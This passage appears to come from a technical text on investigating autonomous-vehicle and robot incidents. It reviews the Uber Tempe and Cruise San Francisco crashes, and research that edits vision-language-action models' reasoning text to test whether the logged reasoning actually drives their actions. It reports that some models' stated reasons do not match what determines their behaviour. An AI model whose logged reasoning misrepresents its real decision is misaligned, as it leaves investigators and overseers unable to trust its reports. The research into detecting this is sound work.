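Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, and it doesn't separate the effect of keeping the history from that of the other changes.

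The car's speed could mislead an investigator too. It fell from 44.6 mph at 2.5 seconds before impact to 40.5 mph at 0.2 seconds because the car was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. But the woman was entering the car's lane at the same time, so the car would naturally seem to be slowing for her. A summary program with access to the labels and the speeds could easily have written "slowed for bicycle".

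A record of brake commands alone would also have hidden when the software registered an emergency, because the second that followed would have looked just like the seconds before it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then began what Uber called action suppression, which withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay out of concern that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

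When the period ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.18 seconds later. Because of a slight communication delay, even the NTSB's investigators could not tell whether the car had begun to carry out the plan before she took over.

Volvo, which built the car, had also fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The Volvo module that normally recorded the braking system's activity therefore held nothing about it for that trip. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Investigators could ask whether Volvo's braking would have helped only because they knew it existed and was off.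 Uber's system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee the data were complete, though it also inspected the car and went through the recordings frame by frame. Cruise said its internal analysis had found the same causes.

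The most important label was "side impact". The car's collision software classified impacts as front, rear, left side or right side from its record of where nearby objects had been just before contact. At that moment the laser scanners detected little of the woman except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car, although the front bumper had hit her. It treated side impacts as less severe than frontal ones, so the car pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

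The car was already in the outermost lane. Its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off again and reached 7.7 mph.

As in Tempe, the car's classification of the woman was unstable. It tracked her correctly for more than half a minute, but after the Nissan hit her it identified her only intermittently, and the last correct label came 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi struck her. The error was in where the software placed her. Exponent concluded that the changing label was not why the car drove on and dragged her, because after a collision the software responded to anything other than a motor vehicle as it would to a pedestrian. A changing label was part of the cause in Tempe, so an engineer who did not know this rule might well suspect it in San Francisco too.

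The car made its final stop because its left rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others, which put the car into one of the degraded states on its fault scale, 5.8 seconds after the impact. This stop is just as easy to misread, because a woman was trapped underneath, which suggests that the car had found her there. Its sensors briefly detected her legs, but the software never classified or tracked them. In the invented set of 100 stops, this one would be among the 10 that the wheel-slip guard triggered.

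Exponent describes this as "an immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman notes that Cruise's definition of the degraded state called for the car to slow gradually, and that without the degraded state the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

An accurate label can leave out just as much. Before the Nissan hit her, the woman had walked across the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi had correctly labelled her a pedestrian. Koopman points out that it accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, gaining about 8 mph. A learned model had predicted that she would be out of the way before the robotaxi arrived. A reader who saw only the word "pedestrian" in a log would not learn of that prediction and would probably expect the robotaxi to have slowed down.

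About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi struck the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could have led to a collision between them. The software compared each path with the robotaxi's planned route but did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might collide with each other, so no log entry could have shown that it foresaw that first collision. An investigator can find the possible collision only by comparing the two predicted paths.

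The people who described the crash also lost information about timing. A few hours later, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car had stopped for only that twentieth of a second. According to the law firm that investigated Cruise's response, the staff did not yet know that the car had moved again. The first clip the car sent to its remote assistants was three seconds long and showed only the collision, although assistants who connected to the live video moments later saw the car pulling over.

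In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to the road-safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary after the impact. Cruise later admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation of a crash, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Investigators therefore have reason to obtain the car's original data as well as the company's account.

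## Changing the log's content to see whether the action changes

The corridor log fits several explanations of why the robot stayed where it was, and rereading its six lines won't show which is right. An engineer who has the robot's recorded sensor data can run an edit test. She changes an entry or a piece of reasoning text, reruns the decision with everything else the same, and checks whether the action changes. If it does, the action depended on what she edited.

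### Replaying the corridor

For a robot with separate modules, the engineer replays a timestamped recording of the raw measurements through the same software on a bench and checks that the planner times out and holds, as it did in the corridor. Then she runs the recording again, removes the person from the perception module's output at 12.0 seconds, and compares the new plan with the old one. She has to change the variable that the planner reads. Editing "person 0.62" in the log file would not affect the plan, because the planner never reads that file.

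She also has to choose the new value carefully. If the planner ignores detections that score below 0.7, lowering the score from 0.62 to zero will change nothing, and she may wrongly conclude that the planner doesn't respond to people. She could avoid this mistake by raising the score to 0.75.

A single edit may not distinguish between the possible explanations. The table shows what the engineer would find under four of them if she removed the person, lifted the planner's time limit, or did both.

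| Why the robot held | Person removed | Time limit lifted | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops for people, and a timeout alone would not stop it | moves | holds | moves |
| It stops on a timeout, and the person did not affect the timeout | holds | moves | moves |
| It stops on a timeout, and the person slowed the search until it timed out | moves | moves | moves |
| It stops for either, and it would have timed out without the person | holds | holds | moves |

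In the last row, the robot keeps holding after each separate edit because the person and the timeout were each enough to stop it. An engineer who tried the edits one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Timing can spoil a replay before she edits anything. The planner's time limit is measured in real time, so a faster computer on the bench may finish the search without timing out. Messages between modules may also arrive in a different order, so that the planner starts its search just before the detection arrives instead of just after. Replaying the recorded clock and message order helps, but it doesn't reproduce how busy the robot's processor was.

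Randomness causes a similar problem. Many planners try randomly chosen routes, so two runs on identical data can end differently. The engineer can fix the seed, the number that determines the random sequence, but an edit may change how many random numbers the software uses, which shifts every later random choice. To account for this, the engineer can replay both the original and edited logs many times. If the robot stops in 20 of 20 unedited replays but only 2 of 20 with the person removed, the person's presence affected whether it stopped. If it stops in only 12 of 20 unedited replays, the original stop was partly due to chance.

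Trinh and colleagues' simulated experiments show roughly how exact a replay can be. They made their network always choose its most likely output and ran the same 200 episodes four times, on two graphics processors and two host computers. Every episode ended the same way each time. They also rebuilt an earlier software environment from its installation recipe and corrected the one version mismatch they could find. Even so, 3 of 200 episodes ended differently, and 9 of 200 did when they repeated the comparison with misleading instructions. An investigator who replays a crash on updated software should therefore expect some differences that her edit did not cause.

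A replay is also reliable only up to and including the first changed decision. Once the edited plan sends the robot somewhere new, the recording still shows the corridor from where the robot actually stood, so the engineer needs a simulator to follow the consequences.

### Replacing reasoning text

A VLA may have no variable labelled "person", but if it generates reasoning text, an engineer can replace that text. She saves the camera images, the instruction and any other inputs from one moment, runs the network until it has generated its text, and stops it before it computes an action. She then substitutes different text and has the network compute the action from that text and the saved inputs. If the network uses random numbers to generate a path, she also fixes the seed.

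Before editing the log, the experimenter should reinsert the network's own text unchanged. The action should stay the same. If it changes, inserting text is itself disturbing the network.

Networks can also react to wording that makes no difference to the meaning. If "slow down for the cyclist" becomes "speed up, the road is clear" and the path moves by 0.9 metres, some of that movement may come merely from the network's meeting unfamiliar words. Manalu and colleagues deal with this by means of a paraphrase control. For each scene s, they measure how far an edit T moves the planned path:

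d_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s))

Here a_self is the path that the model plans from its own text, a_T is the path after the edit, and D is the trajectory displacement between them, the average distance in metres between matching points. They measure the same thing for a paraphrase P, which rewords the text without changing its meaning, and subtract:

Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_P(s)

If the edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase by 0.3 metres, the edit's effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 metres. A result near zero means the changed meaning moved the path no more than rewording did.

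The subtraction is only approximate, because distances in different directions can't simply be added. Suppose that at one point on the path the new wording shifts the car 0.3 metres sideways and the new meaning shifts it 0.4 metres forward. The total shift is 0.5 metres, so subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.2, half the true effect of the meaning. The formula also ignores direction. If the car should move right after an edit but moves left instead, the result is the same as if it had moved the same distance to the right.

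### Correct text under a wrong instruction

Researchers first edited a robot's reasoning text to correct its behavior. Zawalski and colleagues, who introduced embodied chain of thought, rewrote the text once per run using human feedback. According to Trinh and colleagues, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. The robot's instruction was correct throughout, and the new text fixed the network's own mistakes. This shows that text can change what a robot does. However, the rewritten text contained a person's knowledge of the scene, so the result is a poor guide to how much a robot relies on text it writes unaided.

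Trinh and colleagues designed a stricter test of dependence. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks that share one scene. Every goal is possible in that scene, so the camera image cannot show which one the robot should pursue. They replaced each object's name with another from a list of 29, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They made this edit to the instruction, to DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text, or to neither, and ran 600 episodes in each of four conditions.

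| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | written by the network as usual | 97.3% |
| correct | object names swapped | 76.5% |
| object names swapped | written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| object names swapped | written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the main test. The robot had the same wrong instruction in both, but in the last row Trinh and colleagues also ran the network on the correct instruction at every step and inserted the text it wrote. Success rose by 47.8 percentage points, and it rose on all ten tasks. The success rate for turning on the stove went from 3.3% to 90%, though the rate for putting a wine bottle on a rack went only from 0% to 10%. Since only the inserted text named the real goal, the network could not have been ignoring its text.

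Even with the correct text, the robot remained 38.0 points below the clean runs. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points before running the test, because they believed the text carried nearly all the information about which object to use. The gap may have been larger because the wrong instruction can reach the action without passing through the text, or because the network does badly when given two conflicting texts.

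The insertion procedure may also account for part of the gap. It duplicated the markers around the reasoning text, which doesn't happen in normal operation. When Trinh and colleagues reinserted the network's own text at a single moment, the first movement changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest positional component. They did not measure how the duplication affects success over whole runs. The markers don't name a goal, so they can't explain why the correct text helped, but they could make the 47.8 and 38.0 too large or too small.

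It is also unclear whether the robot improved because it gained correct text or because it lost wrong text. A run with the wrong instruction and no text would distinguish between these explanations. Trinh and colleagues list this run among the controls they still lack.

The second row of the table is closer to what a reader of a log might face. The text named the wrong objects, yet the robot completed the commanded task in about three-quarters of the runs. Trinh and colleagues examined five runs of the stove task. In three, the false text named something that wasn't in the scene, such as a basket, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, it named the cream cheese, which was there, and the robot moved toward it. Five runs of one task are weak evidence, but they suggest that the network follows its instruction instead of the text when the text names something that isn't in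 the scene.

### The same network with its instruction intact

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text and got a more discouraging result. They left the instruction correct and ran the same 100 simulated episodes with each kind of replacement. The robot succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own text, 89% with text that correctly described the scene, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. When they reversed the stated action, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", it succeeded in 91%. None of these differences is statistically clear, and the experiment could have missed real effects of up to about 10 percentage points.

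The text affected the movements. Depending on the replacement, the gripper command differed from the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited stretches of movement. But reversing the stated action changed the gripper command less often than gibberish did, and no edit detectably changed how close the gripper came to its target. Some of the differences in the gripper command may also have little to do with the text, because the robot was moving as the edits took effect, and any small disturbance early in an episode would leave it in a slightly different position later.

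A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate network, called TRUST, to predict whether a half-written text would be correct and to steer the wording if an error seemed likely. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, as judged by another AI model. But the overall success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

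The instruction explains much of the difference between these results and the 47.8-point gain in the same network. In the main test by Trinh and colleagues, the instruction was wrong, so the robot could get the goal only from the correct text. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the robot could still get the goal from it when the text was bad. Their finding that the robot managed without any text fits this explanation well.

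The instruction doesn't explain the whole difference, because Trinh and colleagues also swapped object names in the text while the instruction was correct, and success fell by 20.8 points. When Karnik and colleagues changed the objects named in the text, success was 87%, one point higher than with the original text. Part of this gap probably comes from the tasks. The 20.8-point drop was on one group of LIBERO tasks. On the other three groups, the name swap lowered success by only 3.2 to 6.2 points, because the scene narrows down what the robot should do. Karnik and colleagues used a variant of the benchmark that covers all four groups, with altered textures, lighting and clutter. If their 100 episodes drew equally on the four groups, the earlier results would predict a loss of about 8 points. Their data are compatible with a loss of up to 5 points, so the choice of tasks would explain nearly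 all of the gap.

Trinh and colleagues also replaced every mention of every object at every step, while Karnik and colleagues changed only one category of statement at a time, which left stretches without such statements unedited. A text that misnames an object in one sentence may still contain enough clues to the right one. Trinh and colleagues also tried six other ways of damaging the text, including shuffling its sentences and reversing words for direction, and the name swap did the most harm. So the two papers may largely agree that DeepThinkVLA takes the name of an object from its text when it has to, and makes little use of what the text adds about grasping, releasing or where things are.

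That explanation is untested, but it could be tested by running both sets of edits on LIBERO-Goal, with the correct instruction and with a wrong one. Karnik and colleagues also used a version of DeepThinkVLA that had been further trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network practises a task and is rewarded for good results. If Trinh and colleagues used a different version, that could also be part of the explanation.

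Other networks can depend much more on their text. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment that paired the reasoning text of a robot network called GraspVLA with mismatched instructions. The network carried out the task described in the text in 94.2% of trials and never carried out the one in the instruction. An engineer would have much better grounds for treating the text in a GraspVLA log as the robot's plan.

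### Four driving models

In driving, the distance between two planned paths can reveal smaller changes than success or failure can. Manalu and colleagues edited the text of AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset, and repeated each comparison with three random seeds.

Two of their edits removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with dots of the same length. The other three changed the driving decision by having a language model rewrite it (for instance, turning a nudge to the left around a truck into a nudge to the right), negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a sentence from another scene. The table shows how far the path moved on average, in metres, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The last column shows how far it moved when the researchers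 blanked the cameras, without that subtraction.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Dots | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Other scene's decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
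| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with the wrong text did. This doesn't show that they were following the text's reasoning, because they always have text at that point in normal operation and its absence alone may disrupt them. For ORION, reversing the decision in the text changed the path no more than paraphrasing the text did.

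Alpamayo-1.5 did the opposite. All three changes to its decision moved the path by about half a metre or more, and the largest effect was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting its sentence had almost exactly the same effect as rewording it. The model apparently can plan roughly the same path without the sentence, but a wrong sentence can change the path. An edit test may therefore reveal an influence that makes little difference when the sentence and the images agree, as they ordinarily do.

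The older Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the rewritten decision. Manalu and colleagues note that the two Alpamayo models share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 went through reinforcement learning in its later training. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training included a reward for paths that matched the model's reasoning. That reward could plausibly explain Alpamayo-1.5's stronger link between text and path, though nobody has tested this by retraining the model without it.

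Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and behaviour are weakly coupled in these models. But they compare the effect of changing the reasoning with the effect of blanking the cameras. A car without cameras may plan almost any path, so even an important influence could look small by comparison. This concern is somewhat reasonable for Alpamayo-1.5, because the rewritten decision moved the end of its path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. On a road, that distance can determine whether the car hits an obstacle.

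It would be better to compare the measured displacement with how far the path should move if the car followed the new text. Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second whose text changes from "keep speed" to "stop". If it braked steadily to a halt over five seconds, it would cover 25 metres instead of 50, and the average displacement over those five seconds would be about 8 metres. Nudging right instead of left might move the path only 1 or 2 metres. An average of 0.64 metres could therefore mean that Alpamayo-1.5 follows the new text fully in a few scenes and not at all in the rest, or slightly in most of them. The averages can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters a great deal to someone investigating a particular crash.

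Under a different measure, the text still had little effect on the paths of AutoVLA and ORION. Changing its meaning moved the paths by at most 26 centimetres on average, and often by only a few centimetres.

### Stated direction and actual direction

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path ended on the side given in its unedited text, using the scenes in which the text committed the car to moving left or right. AutoVLA's path agreed with its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, or 93%, and in 66 of 74 on the other dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's agreed in only 71 of 155, or 46%, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

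On these figures the Alpamayo models do no better than chance, but the end of a path is a poor measure of a brief nudge. A car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane finishes roughly where it would have finished anyway, and a slight bend in the road could put that point on either side. Most of the examples of Alpamayo-1.5's text that Manalu and colleagues print describe nudges of this kind. Its "left" and "right" paths ended only 0.01 metres apart at the median, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA in DriveLM, where many of the paths were probably turns at junctions. The small gap looks to us more like the result of paths returning to the middle of the lane than of paths contradicting the text half the time. Measuring the largest sideways movement along the path, relative to the lane, would be a fairer test.

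The objection weakens the 46% figure, but it doesn't show that Alpamayo-1.5 does what its text describes. Manalu and colleagues inspected individual cases and found some where the path clearly didn't match the text.

A log whose text always matches the robot's movements may come from a robot whose movements depend little on that text. AutoVLA's text nearly always matches its direction, yet changing the decision in that text hardly changes the path. The text and the path probably both follow from the same images and driving instructions. Alpamayo-1.5 scores far worse on agreement but responds far more to edits.

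### Removing the object that the text mentions

An engineer can also edit the scene instead of the text. If a car's text gives a stopped truck as the reason for a nudge, she can erase the truck from the images and let the model write new text and plan a new path. Manalu and colleagues did this for 157 objects named as relevant by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. They used image-editing software that also removes shadows and reflections, and they discarded scenes in which traces of the object remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail-lights.

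The new text never referred to the missing object as if it were still there, which is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on what the cameras show. The planned paths were less consistent. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first gave a stopped truck on the left as the reason for a nudge to the right. After the truck was removed, the text described a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path was almost the same as before. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no overall rate, so it isn't clear how common they are.

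The test measures something different from a text edit. If the text and path both change when the truck disappears, the images may have changed each separately. If the path stays the same, the truck probably wasn't needed for the manoeuvre, although something else in the scene may have been enough to produce it, as in the last row of the corridor table.

### Conflicting results for Alpamayo-1.5

Karnik and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5, unlike DeepThinkVLA, could drive better when given better reasoning text. In one scene, the car was about to turn left, and the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. The researchers replaced this with text that mentioned the yellow left-turn arrow and called for a stop. The car slowed down, and the average distance between the recorded drive and the closest of the model's six sampled paths fell from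 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres.

They then used TRUST to steer the model's text in a driving simulator. Their strongest results come from the 300 of 888 clips in which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded drive. The collision rate in those clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Any new run tends to look better on clips chosen because the original run went badly, so the smaller path errors they report for this group may partly reflect how the clips were chosen. The fall in collisions is more convincing because another method of selecting the text left the collision rate in the same clips unchanged. Over all 888 clips, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

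Karnik and colleagues also count statements about braking. Steering raised the number of these statements in the 300 clips from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total change in speed after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. If those totals are sums over all the statements, the car slowed by an average of about 0.004 metres per second after each one, too little for anyone in the car to notice. The figures support only a very weak connection between the text and the car's speed.

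Chembu and colleagues tested two driving models on a scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the models' text with five incompatible accounts: a pedestrian approaching, a red light that required emergency braking, a reason to accelerate, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo-1.5 planned nearly identical paths for all five, and so did OpenREAD when it had camera images. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's paths began to spread apart. When they also hid the car's recent motion, the paths spread roughly as the five texts called for.

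OpenREAD's text can influence its path, but the cameras and motion history have more influence when they are available. The text had no effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path, even when the model had no other input. Chembu and colleagues take this to mean that its path generator never uses the text. That interpretation conflicts with the half-metre effects that Manalu and colleagues measured and with the left-turn example.

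This null result deserves less weight, partly because it comes from one scene, which the researchers judged by comparing plotted paths, without a paraphrase control. An effect that averages half a metre over many events could be invisible in one of them, particularly on an open road with a green light. The scene's dataset also has a different camera arrangement from the one Alpamayo-1.5 normally uses, whereas Manalu and colleagues chose PhysicalAI-AV because it matches the model's native input. Finally, Alpamayo-1.5 didn't respond in any condition, so the test doesn't confirm that the inserted text reached the path generator. Confirming that would take at least one case in which the same procedure produced an effect, and the hidden-camera runs supplied one only for OpenREAD.

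Elsewhere in their benchmark, Chembu and colleagues changed the model's prompt, for example by asking it to plan as though a light had turned red. ORION planned essentially the same path in 98.7% of these cases, a model called RecogDrive in 89.0%, and WiseAD in only 17.5%. This test changed the prompt rather than the reasoning text, but the range again suggests that an engineer can't assume a result from one driving model applies to another.

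### Reasoning that matters during training

Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a stronger claim, the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that reasoning text in driving models is in general a by-product of planning, not a cause of it. According to Manalu and colleagues, they trained driving models with and without reasoning text, camera images and each scene's written background information. Planning stayed good without the reasoning and even without the images, but got worse without the background information.

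Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing models trained with and without reasoning means comparing different models, each adapted to its own training. The comparison doesn't show how a single trained model responds when its text changes. A model trained without reasoning may find another way to plan well, and one trained with reasoning might still come to rely on it. The large effects in Alpamayo-1.5 count against the hypothesis as a general rule, though the results for AutoVLA and ORION are closer to what it predicts.

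Experiments with robot arms separate the effect of reasoning text in training from its effect at run time. Chen and colleagues trained one network on some examples with reasoning text and some without, so that they could turn the text on or off when the robot ran. With the text off, the network succeeded 89.4% of the time on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. A network that always wrote its reasoning did only slightly better, at 90.8%.

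Extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of training on reasoning text. When Chen and colleagues gave a network meaningless extra words in place of reasoning, success fell by an average of 3.8 points compared with an ordinary VLA. Giving it reasoning as input during training, without training it to produce any, raised success by only 2.9 points. The network seems to benefit most from learning to predict facts such as where an object is, because it then has those facts available internally when it chooses a movement.

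Writing the text did help on the more varied real-robot tasks, where a robot with its text switched off more often picked up the wrong object or ran into things. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network had memorised the reasoning for the simulated tasks because they were so repetitive, but still gained from working through the steps in less familiar situations. A developer can therefore truthfully say that reasoning improved a robot even if the reasoning in its log had almost no effect on what it did.

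### When the text carries the decision

These experiments suggest that text matters most when it supplies something the network can't get elsewhere. DeepThinkVLA used its text to find the right object when the instruction named the wrong one. OpenREAD followed its text when it had no camera images or motion history, but with camera images it planned much the same path whatever the text contained. With a correct instruction, DeepThinkVLA still completed most of the LIBERO-Goal tasks when its text named the wrong objects, but its success rate fell by 20.8 points. Training also matters, since Alpamayo-1.5 responded to changes in the text's meaning that barely affected AutoVLA on the same driving events.

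In routine situations, the images, the instruction and the robot's recent motion usually contain enough to determine the action, so the log's text is probably a reasonable description that had little effect on it. The text may have more effect when the view is poor or the instruction is ambiguous. Its average effect over hundreds of ordinary scenes is therefore weak evidence of its effect in an unusual scene, which is where accidents often happen.

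Whenever possible, an investigator should run the edit test on the incident itself. If a car logged "path clear" and then hit a trolley, she can replace that text with a correct description of the trolley, compare the result with those from several paraphrases of "path clear", and repeat the test with different seeds. If the car still drives at the trolley, she should look for the cause in the camera images and the motion history. If it now stops, the text contributed to the collision, and she should next find out why the model generated it. The test requires the original images, the instruction, the motion history, the seed and the exact version of the model, so she can't run it from a log that keeps only the text.

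## Checking a log against the scene and the robot's movement

An investigator who can't run an edit test may still have the log and the robot's sensor recordings. With these, she can check whether each entry matches the scene, whether the entries follow from one another, and whether the robot's movement carried out the plan in the log.

For the corridor robot, she would look for a person in the camera recording at 12.0 seconds, consider whether "hold" is a sensible response to a person, and check the wheel sensors to see whether the robot stood still. A failed check would show that something is wrong, but a pass is harder to interpret, because the summary "stopped for person" could pass all three checks even if the planner had held only because of the timeout.

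### Better paths without better text

Foutter and colleagues compared versions of an Alpamayo driving model from before and after reinforcement learning, giving both identical inputs from 200 recorded driving scenes. An annotator looked at the camera image and the text from each version, then judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The researchers also noted which version planned a path closer to the recorded drive, separately for sideways position and for distance along the road.

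If the text determined the path, the later version should have planned better paths mostly where its text was better. Its advantage in sideways position was most reliable in those scenes, but it also tended to plan better paths where neither text matched the image and where the earlier version had the better text. Its improvement in distance along the road was about the same whether or not the texts matched the scene, provided the two texts were of similar quality.

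Foutter and colleagues call the link between text and path inconclusive, and the review doesn't support a stronger claim. Dividing 200 scenes into six categories leaves few in some of them. A path can also improve without any change in the reasoning, since "slow down for the car ahead" fits both clumsy and smooth braking. The review shows that a developer can't infer better reasoning text from better driving.

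### Five checks along a chain

Foutter and colleagues then built a planner whose output is easier to check. It first describes the scene and writes a justification for what the car should do. Next it picks a manoeuvre, which consists of one label for speed and one for direction, both from fixed lists. Finally it produces a path of 24 points covering six seconds. The intended order is

image → description → justification → manoeuvre → path

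They check the four neighbouring pairs and one pair that skips a step. The failures in this table are invented examples for a car with a cyclist ahead in its lane.

| Pair | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image and description | The description gives the lane as empty |
| Description and justification | The description has no cyclist, but the justification is to slow down for one |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The justification is to slow down, but the label is for holding a set speed |
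| Manoeuvre and path | The label is "yield", but the path keeps its speed |
| Justification and path | The justification is to stop behind the cyclist, but the path slows a little and passes |

The fifth check is needed because the labels are coarse. In the last row, a path on which the robot slows a little may count as "yield" without doing what the justification described.

Let R(u, v) be 1 if the pair u and v is consistent and 0 if it is not. With o for the image, z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three written steps and a for the path, the overall score is the product

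F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

F is the product of five results, so one failure makes it zero. This works as a strict pass mark, but a wrong colour for a parked car gives the same zero as a missed pedestrian. An investigator would need the five separate results.

### Why a consistent log can still give the wrong reason

Foutter and colleagues prove that a policy must pass these checks to meet the strict ideal described earlier, in which the action depends only on the last step of the text. They call a policy that meets this ideal mechanistically faithful. Replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" in such a policy's text must produce a right turn.

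The proof assumes a perfect judge of consistency. A mechanistically faithful policy generates each step from the one before, so adjacent steps are consistent. The justification and the path are not adjacent, but the justification can affect the path only through the manoeuvre, so the path can be traced back through the manoeuvre to the justification. All five values of R are therefore 1, and so is their product.

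The argument assumes that a step generated from the previous one will make sense given that step. This assumption can fail in a real robot. If a programming error turned every "turn right" into a left-hand path, the text would control the car completely and still fail the fourth check. The robot that brakes for a reflection labelled "person" would fail the first check because its entry is inaccurate, even though the entry is faithful. An engineer who finds a failed check should therefore look for a fault without assuming that the text misreports the computation.

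Foutter and colleagues point out that the converse of the theorem is false, because a policy can pass every check while choosing its action without using the text. A car built like OmniDrive, which plans its path without using its text, could do this. It could pass if, whenever a pedestrian was ahead, it wrote "pedestrian ahead, slow down", picked the label "yield" and slowed down, and otherwise wrote that the road was clear and kept its speed.

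This car passes all five checks in every scene. If an engineer replaced its text with "road clear, keep speed", it would still slow down for the pedestrian. But its ordinary logs would be identical to those of a car that takes its path from the text, so the engineer could not distinguish the two by collecting more logs. AutoVLA may be fairly close to this case, since its paths matched its text but hardly changed when the text was edited.

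### Pinocchio

Checking thousands of logs by hand is slow, so Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, Pinocchio, to do it. They gathered 40,000 examples in equal parts from four sources: annotations that Google's Gemini model had written for recorded drives, the planner's own output, records with mismatched parts swapped in, and records to which a language model had added contradictions. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each of the five pairs from the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed. They trained Pinocchio, a smaller model with about four billion parameters, to reproduce those judgments.

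To check Gemini's verdicts, four people labelled 100 of the examples. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority label 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Agreement was lowest for the first two pairs, image with description and description with justification, where the people also agreed least with one another. Pinocchio was also least accurate on these two pairs. On 250 unseen examples, its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent pairs, was 81% and 78% for these two and between 88% and 94% for the rest.

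Foutter and colleagues used the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning on about 100,000 driving scenes. Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the planner's reward was

reward = −(trajectory displacement from the recorded drive) + sum of log c(u, v)

where c(u, v) is the probability Pinocchio gives that a pair is consistent, and the sum covers the five pairs. A pair with a probability of 0.9 costs the planner about 0.1, and a pair with a probability of 0.1 costs it 2.3, so the planner gains most by fixing its clearest contradictions.

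They trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany, with Gemini as the judge.

| Reinforcement learning | Displacement from recorded drive | All five pairs | Image and description | Justification and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Rewarded for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Rewarded for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
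| Rewarded by Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

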